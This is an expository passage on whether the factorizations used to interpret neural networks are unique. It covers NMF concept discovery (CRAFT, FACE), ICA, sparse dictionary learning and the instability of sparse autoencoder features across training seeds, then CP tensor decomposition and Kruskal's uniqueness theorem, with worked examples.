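Many image networks apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so their activations suit NMF. In *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018) treated every position in every image of a set as a separate input and factored the activations of a late layer. Each row of B gives the strength of the concepts at one position, so each column can serve as a heat map of one concept. For photographs of a gymnast, a single term covered most of her body. Two terms separated her midsection from her limbs, three separated arms from legs, and the fourth picked out the beam.

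Collins and colleagues read this as a hierarchy in what the network has learned. It also means that "limbs" appears in the explanation with two terms but not with three, and the user chooses the number of terms. Collins and colleagues prefer NMF to methods like the SVD because they find terms that cannot cancel easier to interpret. In describing the method, they give no condition under which the factorization is unique.

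ReLU helps a little with uniqueness because it produces exact zeros in X. A sum of non-negative products is zero only if every product is zero, so each zero in X forces zeros into the factors, and uniqueness depends on those. But these methods commonly average activations over positions, which removes many of the zeros in X. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) cuts images of one class into crops, computes the activations for each crop and averages them over all positions before the factorization. The average is zero only if the activation is zero everywhere in the crop.

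CRAFT ranks the resulting concepts by how strongly random changes to their coefficients affect the network's output. For the class "chain saw", the concepts look like the engine, the saw blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. In one test, people predicted how a classifier would label pictures of huskies and wolves. They were right 91 to 97 percent of the time over three sessions with CRAFT's explanations, compared with 56 to 66 percent without explanations. But on two species of fox, people did worse with the explanations than without them. An explanation can help people make predictions without being unique, so these results don't show whether another factorization would have produced different concepts.

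Fel and colleagues call the factorization "generally not unique", report little variation between runs, and warn that they have no formal guarantee. Counting the zeros in each column of A and B would be an easy first check. Later comparisons with CRAFT use 25 concepts, for which the rule of thumb requires at least 24 zeros per column.

The factorizations are also only approximate, and small errors in the activations can greatly change the network's output. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, selected images that ResNet-34 had classified correctly, replaced their activations with the sum of the NMF terms and reran the final layer. With CRAFT's terms, the network still classified only 40 percent of the images in the class "Train" correctly.

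FACE adds a penalty to the NMF objective for divergence between the network's predictions before and after the replacement. With this penalty, the network kept all of its correct labels in the same test. The table gives averages for ResNet-34 on three image collections and includes ICE, an older NMF method.

| Images | Error in activations: ICE | CRAFT | FACE | Divergence of predictions: ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
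|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.296 | 0.451 | 0.497 | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| COCO | 0.308 | 0.457 | 0.462 | 0.596 | 0.600 | 0.458 |
| CelebA | 0.148 | 0.498 | 0.375 | 0.212 | 0.110 | 0.021 |

ICE reproduces the activations best on all three collections, but its predictions diverge most on two of them and almost as much as CRAFT's on the third. How closely a method reproduces the activations is therefore a poor measure of its faithfulness to the output.

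Bhusal and colleagues also argue that agreement with the predictions helps to single out the right concepts, and they note that unsupervised concept discovery is ill-posed without some such extra assumption. But their penalty depends only on the product ABᵀ, because that is what the final layer receives, so every non-negative factorization of the same product has the same error and the same divergence. The penalty makes the product more faithful but doesn't help choose between its factorizations. The presentation of the method doesn't include separability or scattering conditions either.

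Their deletion test does depend on the individual terms, because it removes the concepts in order of importance and measures how quickly accuracy drops. On ImageNet with ResNet-34, FACE scores 0.891 and CRAFT 0.752, where higher is better. So a few of FACE's concepts contain most of the information the classifier needs. For pictures of rabbits, FACE's top concept is the fur on the body, whereas CRAFT's is the head. Claiming that the network relies on fur rather than on some mixture of fur and head would require knowing that no other factorization of the same product scores as well. The spread between runs doesn't show whether this is true, because FACE computes its starting values from an SVD, and runs with the same starting values tend to produce the same factors.

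### Independent sources

Suppose an activation vector is x = As, where the coefficients in s vary from input to input and are statistically independent, each with variance one. The covariance matrix of x is then AAᵀ. Replacing A by AQ, for any rotation Q, gives the same covariance matrix, as in factor analysis. Only other properties of the distribution can distinguish A from AQ.

If the entries of s are independent standard Gaussians, even unlimited data can't distinguish A from AQ, where Q is a rotation. The joint density of two such entries depends only on s₁² + s₂², the squared distance from the origin, so rotation leaves it unchanged and the new coefficients are again independent standard Gaussians.

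Now let s₁ and s₂ be coin flips, each equal to 1 or −1, so the possible points are the four corners of a square. Rotating by 45 degrees gives the coefficients (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2. These are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever one is nonzero, the other is zero. The average fourth power is 1 for s₁, 2 for a rotated coefficient, and 3 for a Gaussian with the same variance. Mixing independent sources brings them closer to a Gaussian, and many algorithms for independent component analysis (ICA) undo the mixing by searching for the least Gaussian directions.

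Pierre Comon proved the general result in *Independent Component Analysis, A New Concept?* (1994). If the sources are independent, at most one of them is Gaussian, and the columns of A are linearly independent, then A is unique up to the order and scale of its columns. The proof relies on a theorem from the 1950s by Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich. If two weighted sums of independent variables are themselves independent, then every variable that has a nonzero weight in both sums must be Gaussian. Without Gaussian variables, no source can therefore contribute to two independent sums, and this rules out mixing. (The averages of products of four coordinates, which include the fourth powers above, form a tensor with four modes, so ICA uses more than a matrix.)

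When the independence assumption is applied to a layer, the factors depend on the inputs as well as the weights. If the inputs to the example matrix X are two independent coin flips, ICA on the outputs recovers the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2), which are the columns of X. If instead the sum and difference of the inputs are independent and not Gaussian, ICA recovers (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are the eigenvectors of X. The weights are the same in both cases, so an analyst who has only the weight matrix can't use independence to determine the factors.

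Independence is also a doubtful assumption for concepts. An engine and a saw blade tend to appear in the same picture, and words about courts tend to appear with words about lawyers. Comon's theorem also applies only when there are no more sources than entries in x, but sparse autoencoders usually have many more atoms than x has entries.

### Sparse codes

Under a sparsity assumption, each input combines only a few atoms from a list that can be long. For example, if three atoms in three-dimensional space don't lie in one plane, and each data vector combines two of them, the data lie on three planes through the origin. Each pair of planes meets in a line along one of the atoms, and no other three directions span the planes in pairs. If every vector combined all three atoms, the data would fill the space, and any three linearly independent directions would fit equally well.

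Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer prove a general uniqueness theorem in *When Can Dictionary Learning Uniquely Recover Sparse Data from Subsamples?* (2015). Suppose that every data vector combines at most k of a dictionary's m atoms. Suppose also that different codes with at most k nonzero coefficients always give different vectors, which is guaranteed if every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent, and that the data include enough different combinations of every set of k atoms. Then any other dictionary of m atoms that reproduces all the data exactly, with at most k atoms per vector, has the same atoms up to order and scale.

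The main step is a count. Let C be the number of ways to choose k atoms out of m. Suppose that for each choice, the data contain more than (k − 1)C vectors built from those atoms, and that any k of these vectors are linearly independent. A rival dictionary also has only C sets of k atoms, so at least k of the vectors must be built from the same rival set. Because those k vectors are independent, the original set and the rival set span the same k-dimensional subspace. This is true for every choice of k atoms, so a combinatorial argument about where the subspaces meet then identifies the individual atoms, as with the three planes. In total, kC² well-chosen vectors are enough.

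Sparse autoencoders are far from meeting these conditions. One autoencoder in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* has 16,384 atoms, of which at most 64 are active on each input. There are more than 10¹⁸⁰ ways to choose those 64 atoms, but the autoencoder was trained on only a billion activation vectors. The theorem gives a sufficient amount of data, so having less doesn't prove that the atoms are ambiguous, but the theorem no longer guarantees that they are unique. The autoencoder also fits the data inexactly, explaining about 89 percent of the variance, and its user has to guess the number of atoms, which the theorem takes as known.

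The theorem covers every exact solution, but gradient descent may never reach one. An autoencoder also computes its coefficients with a single matrix multiplication followed by a simple nonlinear function, which may miss the best sparse code even if the atoms are right. If training runs with different random seeds produce different atoms, either the problem has several good solutions or training stopped short of the best one.

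### How much changes with the seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 atoms each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. They were TopK autoencoders, which keep the k largest coefficients for each input and set the rest to zero.

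Each atom has an encoder vector, which helps compute its coefficient, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired every atom of one run with exactly one atom of the other to maximize the average cosine between partners, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They counted an atom as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. By this standard, the two runs shared 42 percent of their atoms.

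The share was only 30 percent for a layer of Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, and autoencoders with about 131,000 atoms. Across nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the atoms in an average run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This percentage falls as more runs are compared, but a curve that levels off above zero fits the decline better than one that falls to zero.

The overlap fell with more atoms and with larger k, and it rose with longer training. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the coefficients, agreed more across seeds than TopK ones. Earlier work on GPT-2 had found that different seeds shared more than 90 percent of atoms, but it used this penalty and smaller dictionaries.

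Many of the atoms without a counterpart had good descriptions. One run contained an atom for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could tell where the atom was active with 87 percent accuracy. The atom's nearest partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to single characters inside longer words. The court-citation atom may describe something real in the activations, but a researcher with only the other seed would have had no reason to report it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that such autoencoders provide a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

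*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* measures the same problem one atom at a time. Its main experiment uses 96 TopK autoencoders, trained on layer 7 of GPT-2 with identical data. An atom reappears in another run if any decoder vector in that run has a cosine of at least 0.7 with the atom's own. An atom is stable if it reappears in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 percent. On average, atoms reappeared in about 75 percent of the runs. These results aren't comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, which look much worse, because that earlier study also requires the encoder vectors to match and examines different models and layers.

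The table compares the results of different types of autoencoder for that layer, each with 16,384 atoms. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each atom, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary for several values of k at once.

| Type | Active atoms per input | Variance explained | Unstable atoms | Stable atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
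| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

Another table in the study gives 8.0 percent unstable and 44.7 percent stable atoms for what appears to be the same TopK setting, so the second digit is only approximate. The unstable share falls with longer training but levels off at around 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. It also varies widely with the model, layer and dictionary size. It is 0.5 percent in layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B with 16,384 atoms, and 47 percent in layer 7 of Pythia 160M with 65,536.

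Unstable atoms matter less to the network's output. They are active on 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones. Even when four times as many unstable atoms were removed to allow for this, removing them harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones. The word "substring" occurs in 39 percent of the automatic descriptions of unstable atoms and 11 percent of those of stable atoms, while "phrase" occurs in 4 percent for unstable atoms and 32 percent for stable ones. Typical unstable atoms respond to words that start with "Tro" or "Div", while a typical stable one responds to expressions of purpose such as "so as to".

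### Mixing inside a block

The study finds that unstable atoms from different runs share a region of the activation space, whereas mere noise would point in unrelated directions in each run. A simple classifier trained to recognize the unstable atoms of one run from their decoder vectors works almost as well on another run. The main directions that the unstable atoms span in one run also account for most of what the unstable atoms of other runs span.

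We would expect this if rotational freedom affected only some of the atoms. If the mixing matrix M leaves the stable atoms alone and mixes the unstable ones with each other, the individual unstable atoms change. The subspace they span stays the same, just as every exact factorization of a matrix has the same column space. In the ideal case, the seed would determine only which M the training arrives at.

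The study tests this explanation on artificial data built from 100 known atoms in a 32-dimensional space. The first 80 atoms point in general directions, and the other 20 all lie in one plane. Each activation is the sum of 8 atoms. TopK autoencoders with different seeds recovered the first 80 almost perfectly. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true atoms poorly, although the subspaces they spanned in different runs were more similar than expected by chance.

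With k = 8, the theorem of Hillar and Sommer relies on every set of 16 atoms being linearly independent. Any three atoms in a plane are dependent, so the theorem doesn't apply to a dictionary that contains them, and many different codes then give the same vector. If the inputs contain a quantity that varies over a plane, such as an angle, any set of directions spaced reasonably densely around that plane can represent it with one or two active atoms. Sparsity gives no reason to prefer one such set to another.

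A stronger assumption could still decide between them. In the artificial data, every active atom has a coefficient of exactly 1, and the autoencoder doesn't use this fact. The experimenters selected inputs with a single active unstable atom, subtracted the contribution of the other atoms, and grouped what was left into clusters. The centres of the clusters came much closer to the true atoms. So the information was in the data, and the autoencoder's assumptions were too weak to use it. (The procedure needs to know the number of atoms in the plane, so it isn't a practical method.)

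The reappearance rate of about a quarter doesn't fit the explanation very well. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. If each run had spread 20 atoms around the same plane, nearly every atom would have had a neighbour within that angle in every other run, and would have counted as stable. The lower rate suggests that the learned atoms bunch together or point partly out of the plane, so a change of directions inside the plane is not the full explanation.

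The evidence from GPT-2 is also weaker than the term "subspace" may suggest. The study measures effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions that a set of vectors substantially uses. For unstable atoms it is 450 to 500, or 59 to 65 percent of the 768 dimensions, depending on the cutoff, compared with about 80 percent for equally large sets of stable atoms. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture 59 percent of a vector's squared length on average, so two runs would overlap considerably even if nothing linked them. The overlap is informative only to the extent that it exceeds this baseline. The study presents mixing as one mechanism that can produce unstable atoms and doesn't claim that it produces all of them.

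### Are the stable atoms real?

The best argument for the stable atoms is that the procedure doesn't force them to agree. Singular vectors also come out the same every time, but only because the SVD requires them to be at right angles. An autoencoder starts from random directions and can end with any atoms that give a sparse and accurate reconstruction. If 95 percent of the runs reach nearly the same direction, something in the activations probably causes it. In the artificial data, the atoms that reappeared were the true ones.

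A control experiment supports this. The same kind of autoencoder, trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, had a far smaller share of stable atoms. The stable atoms of the trained model therefore depend on what it learned.

The study also built new autoencoders from the atoms that reappeared most often across many runs. After brief further training, these autoencoders explained nearly as much variance as the originals, so the atoms that vary with the seed are largely replaceable for reconstruction. They are not entirely replaceable, since the extra training turned some of the selected atoms into less stable ones, presumably because this improved the fit.

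One reason for caution is that the threshold is loose. The two splits of the identity matrix in the first section use directions with a cosine of 0.707, so a threshold of 0.7 would count them as the same features. Paulo and Belrose found that the cosines of matched atoms fall into a high group and a low group, so many shared atoms probably agree much more closely than the threshold requires. But a study with this threshold mostly detects mixing across many dimensions, and can miss an ambiguity between two atoms that mix only with each other.

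Frequency may also explain part of the difference. Atoms that are active more often have more influence on training, so different runs are more likely to find them. A rare feature could be just as real and still appear in only a few runs. The comparison of how much the atoms matter accounts for frequency, but the division into stable and unstable atoms doesn't.

Finally, all 96 runs share an objective, a dictionary size and a data order, and an artefact of any of these would reappear as reliably as a true feature. The L1 penalty produces the most stable atoms in the table but the worst reconstruction, so the atoms' agreement across seeds may partly reflect the penalty. Dictionary size is the clearest case, since Paulo and Belrose cite work in which a larger autoencoder replaces one atom of a smaller one with several more specific atoms. The general atom could be stable at the smaller size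 and the specific ones at the larger, so comparing seeds at a single size would not show whether the network represents one feature or several.

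## When does a tensor have only one CP decomposition?

Assuming that the factors of a matrix are non-negative, independent or sparse can determine them, but only if the assumption is true. For a tensor with three modes, a small number of terms is often enough to make the CP decomposition unique up to the order of the terms and the scaling of the factors within each term. Mathematicians call this essential uniqueness.

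### Slices that share their factors

Let T = Σᵣ aᵣ ⊗ bᵣ ⊗ cᵣ have R terms and factor matrices A, B and C. Fixing the third index at k leaves a matrix, the slice Tₖ. If cₖᵣ is entry k of cᵣ, then

Tₖ = Σᵣ cₖᵣ aᵣ ⊗ bᵣ = A diag(cₖ) Bᵀ,

where diag(cₖ) is the diagonal matrix of the R weights cₖ₁, …, cₖᵣ. The slices differ only in these weights. Borsoi and colleagues therefore describe a CP decomposition as a joint factorization of several matrices with shared factors. In a bilinear layer, for example, each slice can hold the coefficients of one output.

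A single slice has the rotational freedom of any matrix, but a new choice of A and B has to work for all slices at once. Suppose T has two slices, T₁ with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and T₂ with rows (1, 2) and (0, 2). One exact split of T₁ takes it row by row:

T₁ = (1, 0) ⊗ (1, 1) + (0, 1) ⊗ (0, 1).

With these factors, only the weights of the two terms can change from slice to slice. Weights p and q give a matrix with rows (p, p) and (0, q), and no p turns the first row into (1, 2). The row split of T₁ therefore fails on T₂. Another split is

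T₁ = (1, 0) ⊗ (1, 0) + (1, 1) ⊗ (0, 1).

Here the weights p and q give rows (p, q) and (0, q), so T₁ has the weights 1 and 1, and T₂ has the weights 1 and 2. This yields a decomposition of the whole tensor:

T = (1, 0) ⊗ (1, 0) ⊗ (1, 1) + (1, 1) ⊗ (0, 1) ⊗ (1, 2).

### The eigenvalue argument

There is no need to find this split by trial and error. If A, B and T₁ are invertible, multiplying the second slice by the inverse of the first makes B cancel:

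T₂T₁⁻¹ = A diag(c₂) Bᵀ (Bᵀ)⁻¹ diag(c₁)⁻¹ A⁻¹ = A diag(c₂ᵣ/c₁ᵣ) A⁻¹.

The columns of A are therefore eigenvectors of T₂T₁⁻¹, and the eigenvalues are the ratios of the weights in the two slices.

In the example, T₁⁻¹ has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), and T₂T₁⁻¹ has rows (1, 1) and (0, 2). T₂T₁⁻¹ maps (1, 0) to itself and (1, 1) to (2, 2), so its eigenvectors are the first-mode factors found above. Its eigenvalues, 1 and 2, are the ratios 1/1 and 2/1. Multiplying the slices by A⁻¹ gives the other factors. A⁻¹T₁ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and A⁻¹T₂ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 2). Each row is a second-mode factor times its weight in that slice.

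The same calculation shows that T has no other decomposition with two terms. Any such decomposition would also have invertible A and B, because T₁ has rank two, so its first-mode factors would also be eigenvectors of T₂T₁⁻¹. This matrix has two different eigenvalues, so it has only two eigenvectors apart from scale. The first-mode factors must therefore be the same, and the slices determine the remaining factors.

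If a tensor has more than two slices, we can form two weighted sums of them, with weight vectors x and y. The eigenvalues are then (cᵣ · x)/(cᵣ · y), and for almost every x and y they all differ if no two third-mode factors cᵣ are proportional. A and B don't need to be square, as long as each has R linearly independent columns.

*On the uniqueness of the canonical polyadic decomposition of third-order tensors* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2013) traces the result to Richard Harshman, who credited it to Robert Jennrich in 1970. The first version assumed that the factors in each of the three modes were linearly independent. Harshman soon relaxed this assumption for the third mode, requiring only, as above, that no two factors are proportional.

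The eigenvalues can also be complex, in which case uniqueness can depend on whether complex factors are allowed. Let T₁ be the 2 × 2 identity matrix and let T₂ be a rotation by 90 degrees. T₂T₁⁻¹ turns every real vector, so it has no real eigenvectors, and T has no decomposition into two real terms. T has exactly one decomposition into two complex terms, but infinitely many into three real terms, the fewest possible with real factors. Rotating every first-mode and second-mode factor by the same angle replaces each slice Tₖ by QTₖQᵀ for a rotation Q. This equals Tₖ because rotations of the plane commute, so the sum stays the same while the terms change continuously with the angle.

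### How proportional slices restore the freedom

Now replace T₂ by 2T₁, with rows (2, 2) and (0, 2). T₂T₁⁻¹ is then twice the identity matrix, and every vector is an eigenvector. The whole tensor equals T₁ ⊗ (1, 2), so any factorization of the matrix T₁ gives a decomposition of T. For example, the row split, which failed before, now works:

T = (1, 0) ⊗ (1, 1) ⊗ (1, 2) + (0, 1) ⊗ (0, 1) ⊗ (1, 2).

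This tensor has three modes, but the third adds no constraint because both terms have the same third-mode factor. Their weights therefore change by the same proportion from slice to slice.

The same thing can happen to part of a larger decomposition. *Kruskal's theorem* (Landsberg, 2009) gives the example of two terms that share a first-mode factor, a₁ ⊗ b₁ ⊗ c₁ + a₁ ⊗ b₂ ⊗ c₂. Their sum is the tensor product of a₁ and a rank-two matrix, which can be factored in many ways. A decomposition can therefore be unique only if no two of its factors in the same mode are proportional, however many terms it has.

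### Kruskal's theorem

The eigenvalue argument needs R linearly independent factors in two modes, so R can't exceed the size of either mode. In 1977, Joseph Kruskal proved a uniqueness theorem that also covers some larger values of R. It uses a stricter version of rank, now called the Kruskal rank or k-rank. The k-rank of a matrix is the largest k such that every set of k columns is linearly independent. For example, the columns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) have rank 3 but k-rank 2, because the first, second and fourth lie in one plane. A single pair of proportional columns lowers the k-rank to 1.

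Kruskal proved that if a decomposition with R terms satisfies

k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2R + 2,

then R is the rank of the tensor and the decomposition is essentially unique.

In the original example, the two columns of A are linearly independent, as are the two columns of B and the columns (1, 1) and (1, 2) of C. All three k-ranks are therefore 2, and their sum is 6, which meets Kruskal's bound of 6. With proportional slices, the columns of C are (1, 2) and (1, 2), so k_C = 1, the sum drops to 5, and the condition fails.

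A larger example shows what the theorem adds. Let e₁, …, e₄ be the four unit vectors along the axes in four dimensions, let s = (1, 1, 1, 1), and use these five vectors as the factors in every mode:

T = e₁ ⊗ e₁ ⊗ e₁ + … + e₄ ⊗ e₄ ⊗ e₄ + s ⊗ s ⊗ s.

Five vectors in four dimensions are never linearly independent, so the eigenvalue argument doesn't apply. But any four of these are independent, so each k-rank is 4. The three k-ranks sum to 12, which satisfies Kruskal's condition because 2 × 5 + 2 is also 12. Landsberg notes that for an I × I × I tensor, the condition can hold for up to 3I/2 − 1 terms.

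To apply the theorem, an analyst needs only one decomposition, from any source. Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz (2026), in *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions*, point out that ruling out all other decompositions can be very difficult, even when one is easy to write down. Even computing the rank of a tensor is NP-hard in general.

Kruskal's theorem rules out only other decompositions with R terms or fewer. Longer sums always exist, since one can split a factor. In the two-term example, writing (1, 1) as (1, 0) + (0, 1) splits the second term in two and gives an exact three-term sum with different parts. So a researcher who has no reason to prefer the shortest sum cannot use Kruskal's theorem to conclude that a decomposition is unique. Lovitz and Petrov (2021), in *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, also prove some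 results for longer sums. Under stronger conditions on symmetric tensors, whose terms use the same factor in every mode, they show that any other symmetric decomposition must be longer by more than one term.

### The idea of the proof

The two-term example already shows the main idea. Some combinations of the slices have a lower rank than the others:

2T₁ − T₂ = (1, 0) ⊗ (1, 0) and T₁ − T₂ = −(1, 1) ⊗ (0, 1).

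The weights (2, −1) are perpendicular to (1, 2), the third-mode factor of the second term, so they remove that term. Likewise, the weights (1, −1) remove the first term because they are perpendicular to its third-mode factor, (1, 1). All combinations have rank two except those whose weights are multiples of one of these pairs. An analyst who has only the slices can therefore find the low-rank combinations and use their weights to work out the third-mode factors.

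In general, a combination of slices with weights x is

T(x) = Σᵣ (cᵣ · x) aᵣ ⊗ bᵣ.

If x is perpendicular to all but m of the third-mode factors, T(x) has rank at most m. Kruskal's condition ensures the converse for the values of m that the proof needs, so more than m nonzero terms can't add up to a matrix of rank m or less.

For the five-term tensor, the useful value is m = 2. If x makes w of the five terms active, the active factors span min(w, 4) dimensions in each of the first two modes, so T(x) has rank at least 2·min(w, 4) − w by Sylvester's rank inequality. This bound is 3 for w = 3, 4 for w = 4 and 3 for w = 5. A nonzero T(x) with rank at most two therefore has at most two active terms, so x is perpendicular to at least three of the five third-mode factors. The vectors perpendicular to any three of these factors form a line, and there are ten ways to choose three factors out of five,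 so the low-rank combinations form exactly ten lines. Each third-mode factor is perpendicular to six of these lines, and no other direction is perpendicular to six of them, so the ten lines determine the five factors up to scale.

Any other decomposition of the tensor must produce the same matrices T(x), and so the same ten lines. Kruskal's permutation lemma, a counting argument about hyperplanes and the points they contain, shows in general that the other decomposition must have the same third-mode factors. The same reasoning applies to the other two modes. These factors could still be paired differently, for example a₁ with b₂, so a last step shows that they combine into the same terms.

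Kruskal's proof took 16 pages, which Landsberg reduced to two by putting the same ideas in geometric language. Lovitz and Petrov instead subtract one decomposition from the other, so that 2R rank-one terms add up to zero. They prove that a collection of at most Σⱼ(dⱼ − 1) + 1 rank-one terms, where dⱼ is the dimension of the span of the mode-j factors, splits into two groups whose spans have only zero in common. Each group must then add up to zero by itself. Under Kruskal's condition, the splitting can continue until every group is a pair, one term from each decomposition, that cancels exactly. In the two-term example, there are four terms and the limit is four. With proportional slices, the third-mode factors span one dimension instead of two, which lowers the limit to three.

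A unique decomposition can still be hard to find. *An Algorithmic Proof of Kruskal's Tensor Decomposition Theorem* (Bhargava, Schulman and Sivan, 2026) turns the search for low-rank combinations into an algorithm. The algorithm uses these combinations to recover one set of factors, then reduces the problem to the eigenvalue case. Its running time is the size of the tensor raised to a power that grows with a number k, which is at most the smallest of the three k-ranks. The algorithm is therefore practical in principle only when k is small. Bhargava and colleagues call theirs the first algorithmic proof, but Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz credit earlier work by Domanov and De Lathauwer. No known algorithm is efficient for every tensor that meets Kruskal's condition, and nobody has shown that such an algorithm can't exist.

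### More than three modes

Sidiropoulos and Bro (2000), in *On the uniqueness of multilinear decomposition of N-way arrays*, extended the theorem to any number of modes. For d modes the condition is

k₁ + k₂ + … + k_d ≥ 2R + d − 1.

Each additional mode raises the left side by its k-rank and the right side by one, so adding a mode makes the inequality easier to satisfy whenever no two of its factors are proportional. For a matrix, the inequality becomes k₁ + k₂ ≥ 2R + 1, which is impossible because no k-rank exceeds R.

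Independent component analysis fits this pattern. Its four-way tensor of averaged products, minus the values for Gaussian data with the same covariances, is Σᵣ κᵣ aᵣ ⊗ aᵣ ⊗ aᵣ ⊗ aᵣ. Here κᵣ measures how far source r is from Gaussian, and is 1 − 3 = −2 for a coin flip. If the columns of A are linearly independent and no κᵣ is zero, the condition becomes 4R ≥ 2R + 3, which holds for two or more sources.

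With more than three modes, merging some of them first can prove uniqueness for decompositions with more terms. The outer product a ⊗ b, written as one long vector, is then a single factor in a larger mode. Bhargava and colleagues state the theorem that the original decomposition is unique if the modes can be merged into three groups that satisfy the three-mode condition. For example, with six modes of size 4 and factors in general position (with no more linear dependencies than their number forces), the six-mode condition is 24 ≥ 2R + 5, which allows up to R = 9 terms. Merging the modes in pairs gives three modes of size 16, and the three-mode condition, 48 ≥ 2R + 2, allows up to 23.

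### Sharp, but not necessary

Harm Derksen showed in 2013 that Kruskal's inequality is sharp, meaning that the decomposition may not be unique if the sum of the k-ranks is one too small. His example is a set of rank-one tensors that are linearly dependent, although every smaller subset is independent. Writing this dependence as an equation and moving half of the terms to the other side gives two decompositions of the same tensor. *Toward a generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2018) reuses this example.

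A set like this is easy to build. For any number t, let

v(t) = (1, t, t²) ⊗ (1, t) ⊗ (1, t).

Every entry of v(t) is a power of t no higher than the fourth. The fifth differences of such powers vanish, which gives the identity

v(0) + 10 v(2) + 5 v(4) = 5 v(1) + 10 v(3) + v(5).

Both sides are exact three-term decompositions of the same 3 × 2 × 2 tensor, and they have no term in common. The k-ranks on each side are 3, 2 and 2, which sum to 7, but Kruskal's theorem requires 8. Using the vector (1, t, t², t³, t⁴) in all three modes, with t from 0 to 13, gives a 5 × 5 × 5 tensor with two disjoint decompositions of seven terms each. Here the k-ranks sum to 15, and the theorem requires 16. This tensor has rank seven by a lower bound of Lovitz and Petrov, so no decomposition has fewer terms.

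Derksen's result means that no theorem using only the k-ranks and the number of terms can improve on Kruskal's. Some decompositions that fail Kruskal's condition are still unique. According to Domanov and De Lathauwer, the condition is necessary for uniqueness when R = 2 or R = 3, but some unique decompositions fail it when R ≥ 4.

The following 3 × 3 × 4 tensor is one of them. Its third-mode factors are the four unit vectors, so each slice is a single rank-one matrix aᵣ ⊗ bᵣ.

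| Term | First-mode factor | Second-mode factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| 4 | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |

The first three vectors in the first mode lie in a plane, so k_A = 2. The other k-ranks are 3 and 4, so the sum is 9, but Kruskal's theorem requires 10. Combining the slices with weights p, q, r and s gives the matrix with rows (p, 0, r), (0, q, r) and (s, s, s). Comparing the rows shows that this matrix has rank one only if exactly one of the weights is nonzero. The four slices are therefore the only rank-one matrices, apart from scale, among all combinations of the slices.

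When the R third-mode factors are linearly independent, as they are here, every matrix aᵣ ⊗ bᵣ in a competing decomposition must be a combination of slices. So if the only rank-one combinations are the original ones, the decomposition is unique. Domanov and De Lathauwer present this criterion, found earlier by Tao Jiang and Nicholas Sidiropoulos, as both necessary and sufficient in this case. It can be hard to check directly for larger R. Alwin Stegeman's simpler test requires k_A ≥ 2 and (ordinary rank of A) + k_B ≥ R + 2, or the same with A and B exchanged. The example passes because 3 + 3 = 6.

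Kruskal's inequality fails for this example because it combines the worst set of factors from each mode, even if these sets belong to different terms. Lovitz and Petrov check each subset of terms separately. For every subset of s ≥ 2 terms, the ordinary ranks of its factors in the three modes must add up to at least 2s + 2. All four terms together have ranks 3, 3 and 4, which add up to the required 10. The first three terms have ranks 2, 3 and 3, which add up to the required 8. The remaining subsets also pass, so the decomposition is unique. This condition proves uniqueness whenever Kruskal's does, and also in some other cases, such as this one.

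The number of subsets doubles with every additional term, which also makes k-ranks slow to compute. Linearly independent factors avoid the problem because their k-rank is R. *Blind Multilinear Identification* (Lim and Comon, 2012) proposes using the angles between factors instead. If μ is the largest absolute cosine between two factors of a mode, the k-rank of that mode is at least the smaller of 1/μ and R. These lower bounds can replace the k-ranks in Kruskal's inequality. For ten terms in three modes, they are large enough if no absolute cosine exceeds 0.136, that is, if every two factors of a mode are within about 8 degrees of perpendicular. The limit at R is necessary, although Lim and Comon introduce their inequality without it. In the row split of the tensor with proportional slices, the first-mode factors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, so 1/μ is infinite, and without the limit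 the test would wrongly certify that decomposition as unique.

Other conditions are necessary for uniqueness whatever the number of terms. The matrices aᵣ ⊗ bᵣ must be linearly independent, and so must the corresponding matrices for the other two pairs of modes. If Σᵣ dᵣ aᵣ ⊗ bᵣ = 0 with some dᵣ nonzero, then replacing each cᵣ by cᵣ + dᵣz, for any nonzero vector z, changes the terms but not the tensor. Also, no linear combination of two or more of the matrices aᵣ ⊗ bᵣ, with nonzero coefficients, can have rank one. If such a combination had rank one, it could replace one of the matrices in it once the third-mode factors are adjusted, which would give another decomposition with R terms.

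### When only some of the factors are unique

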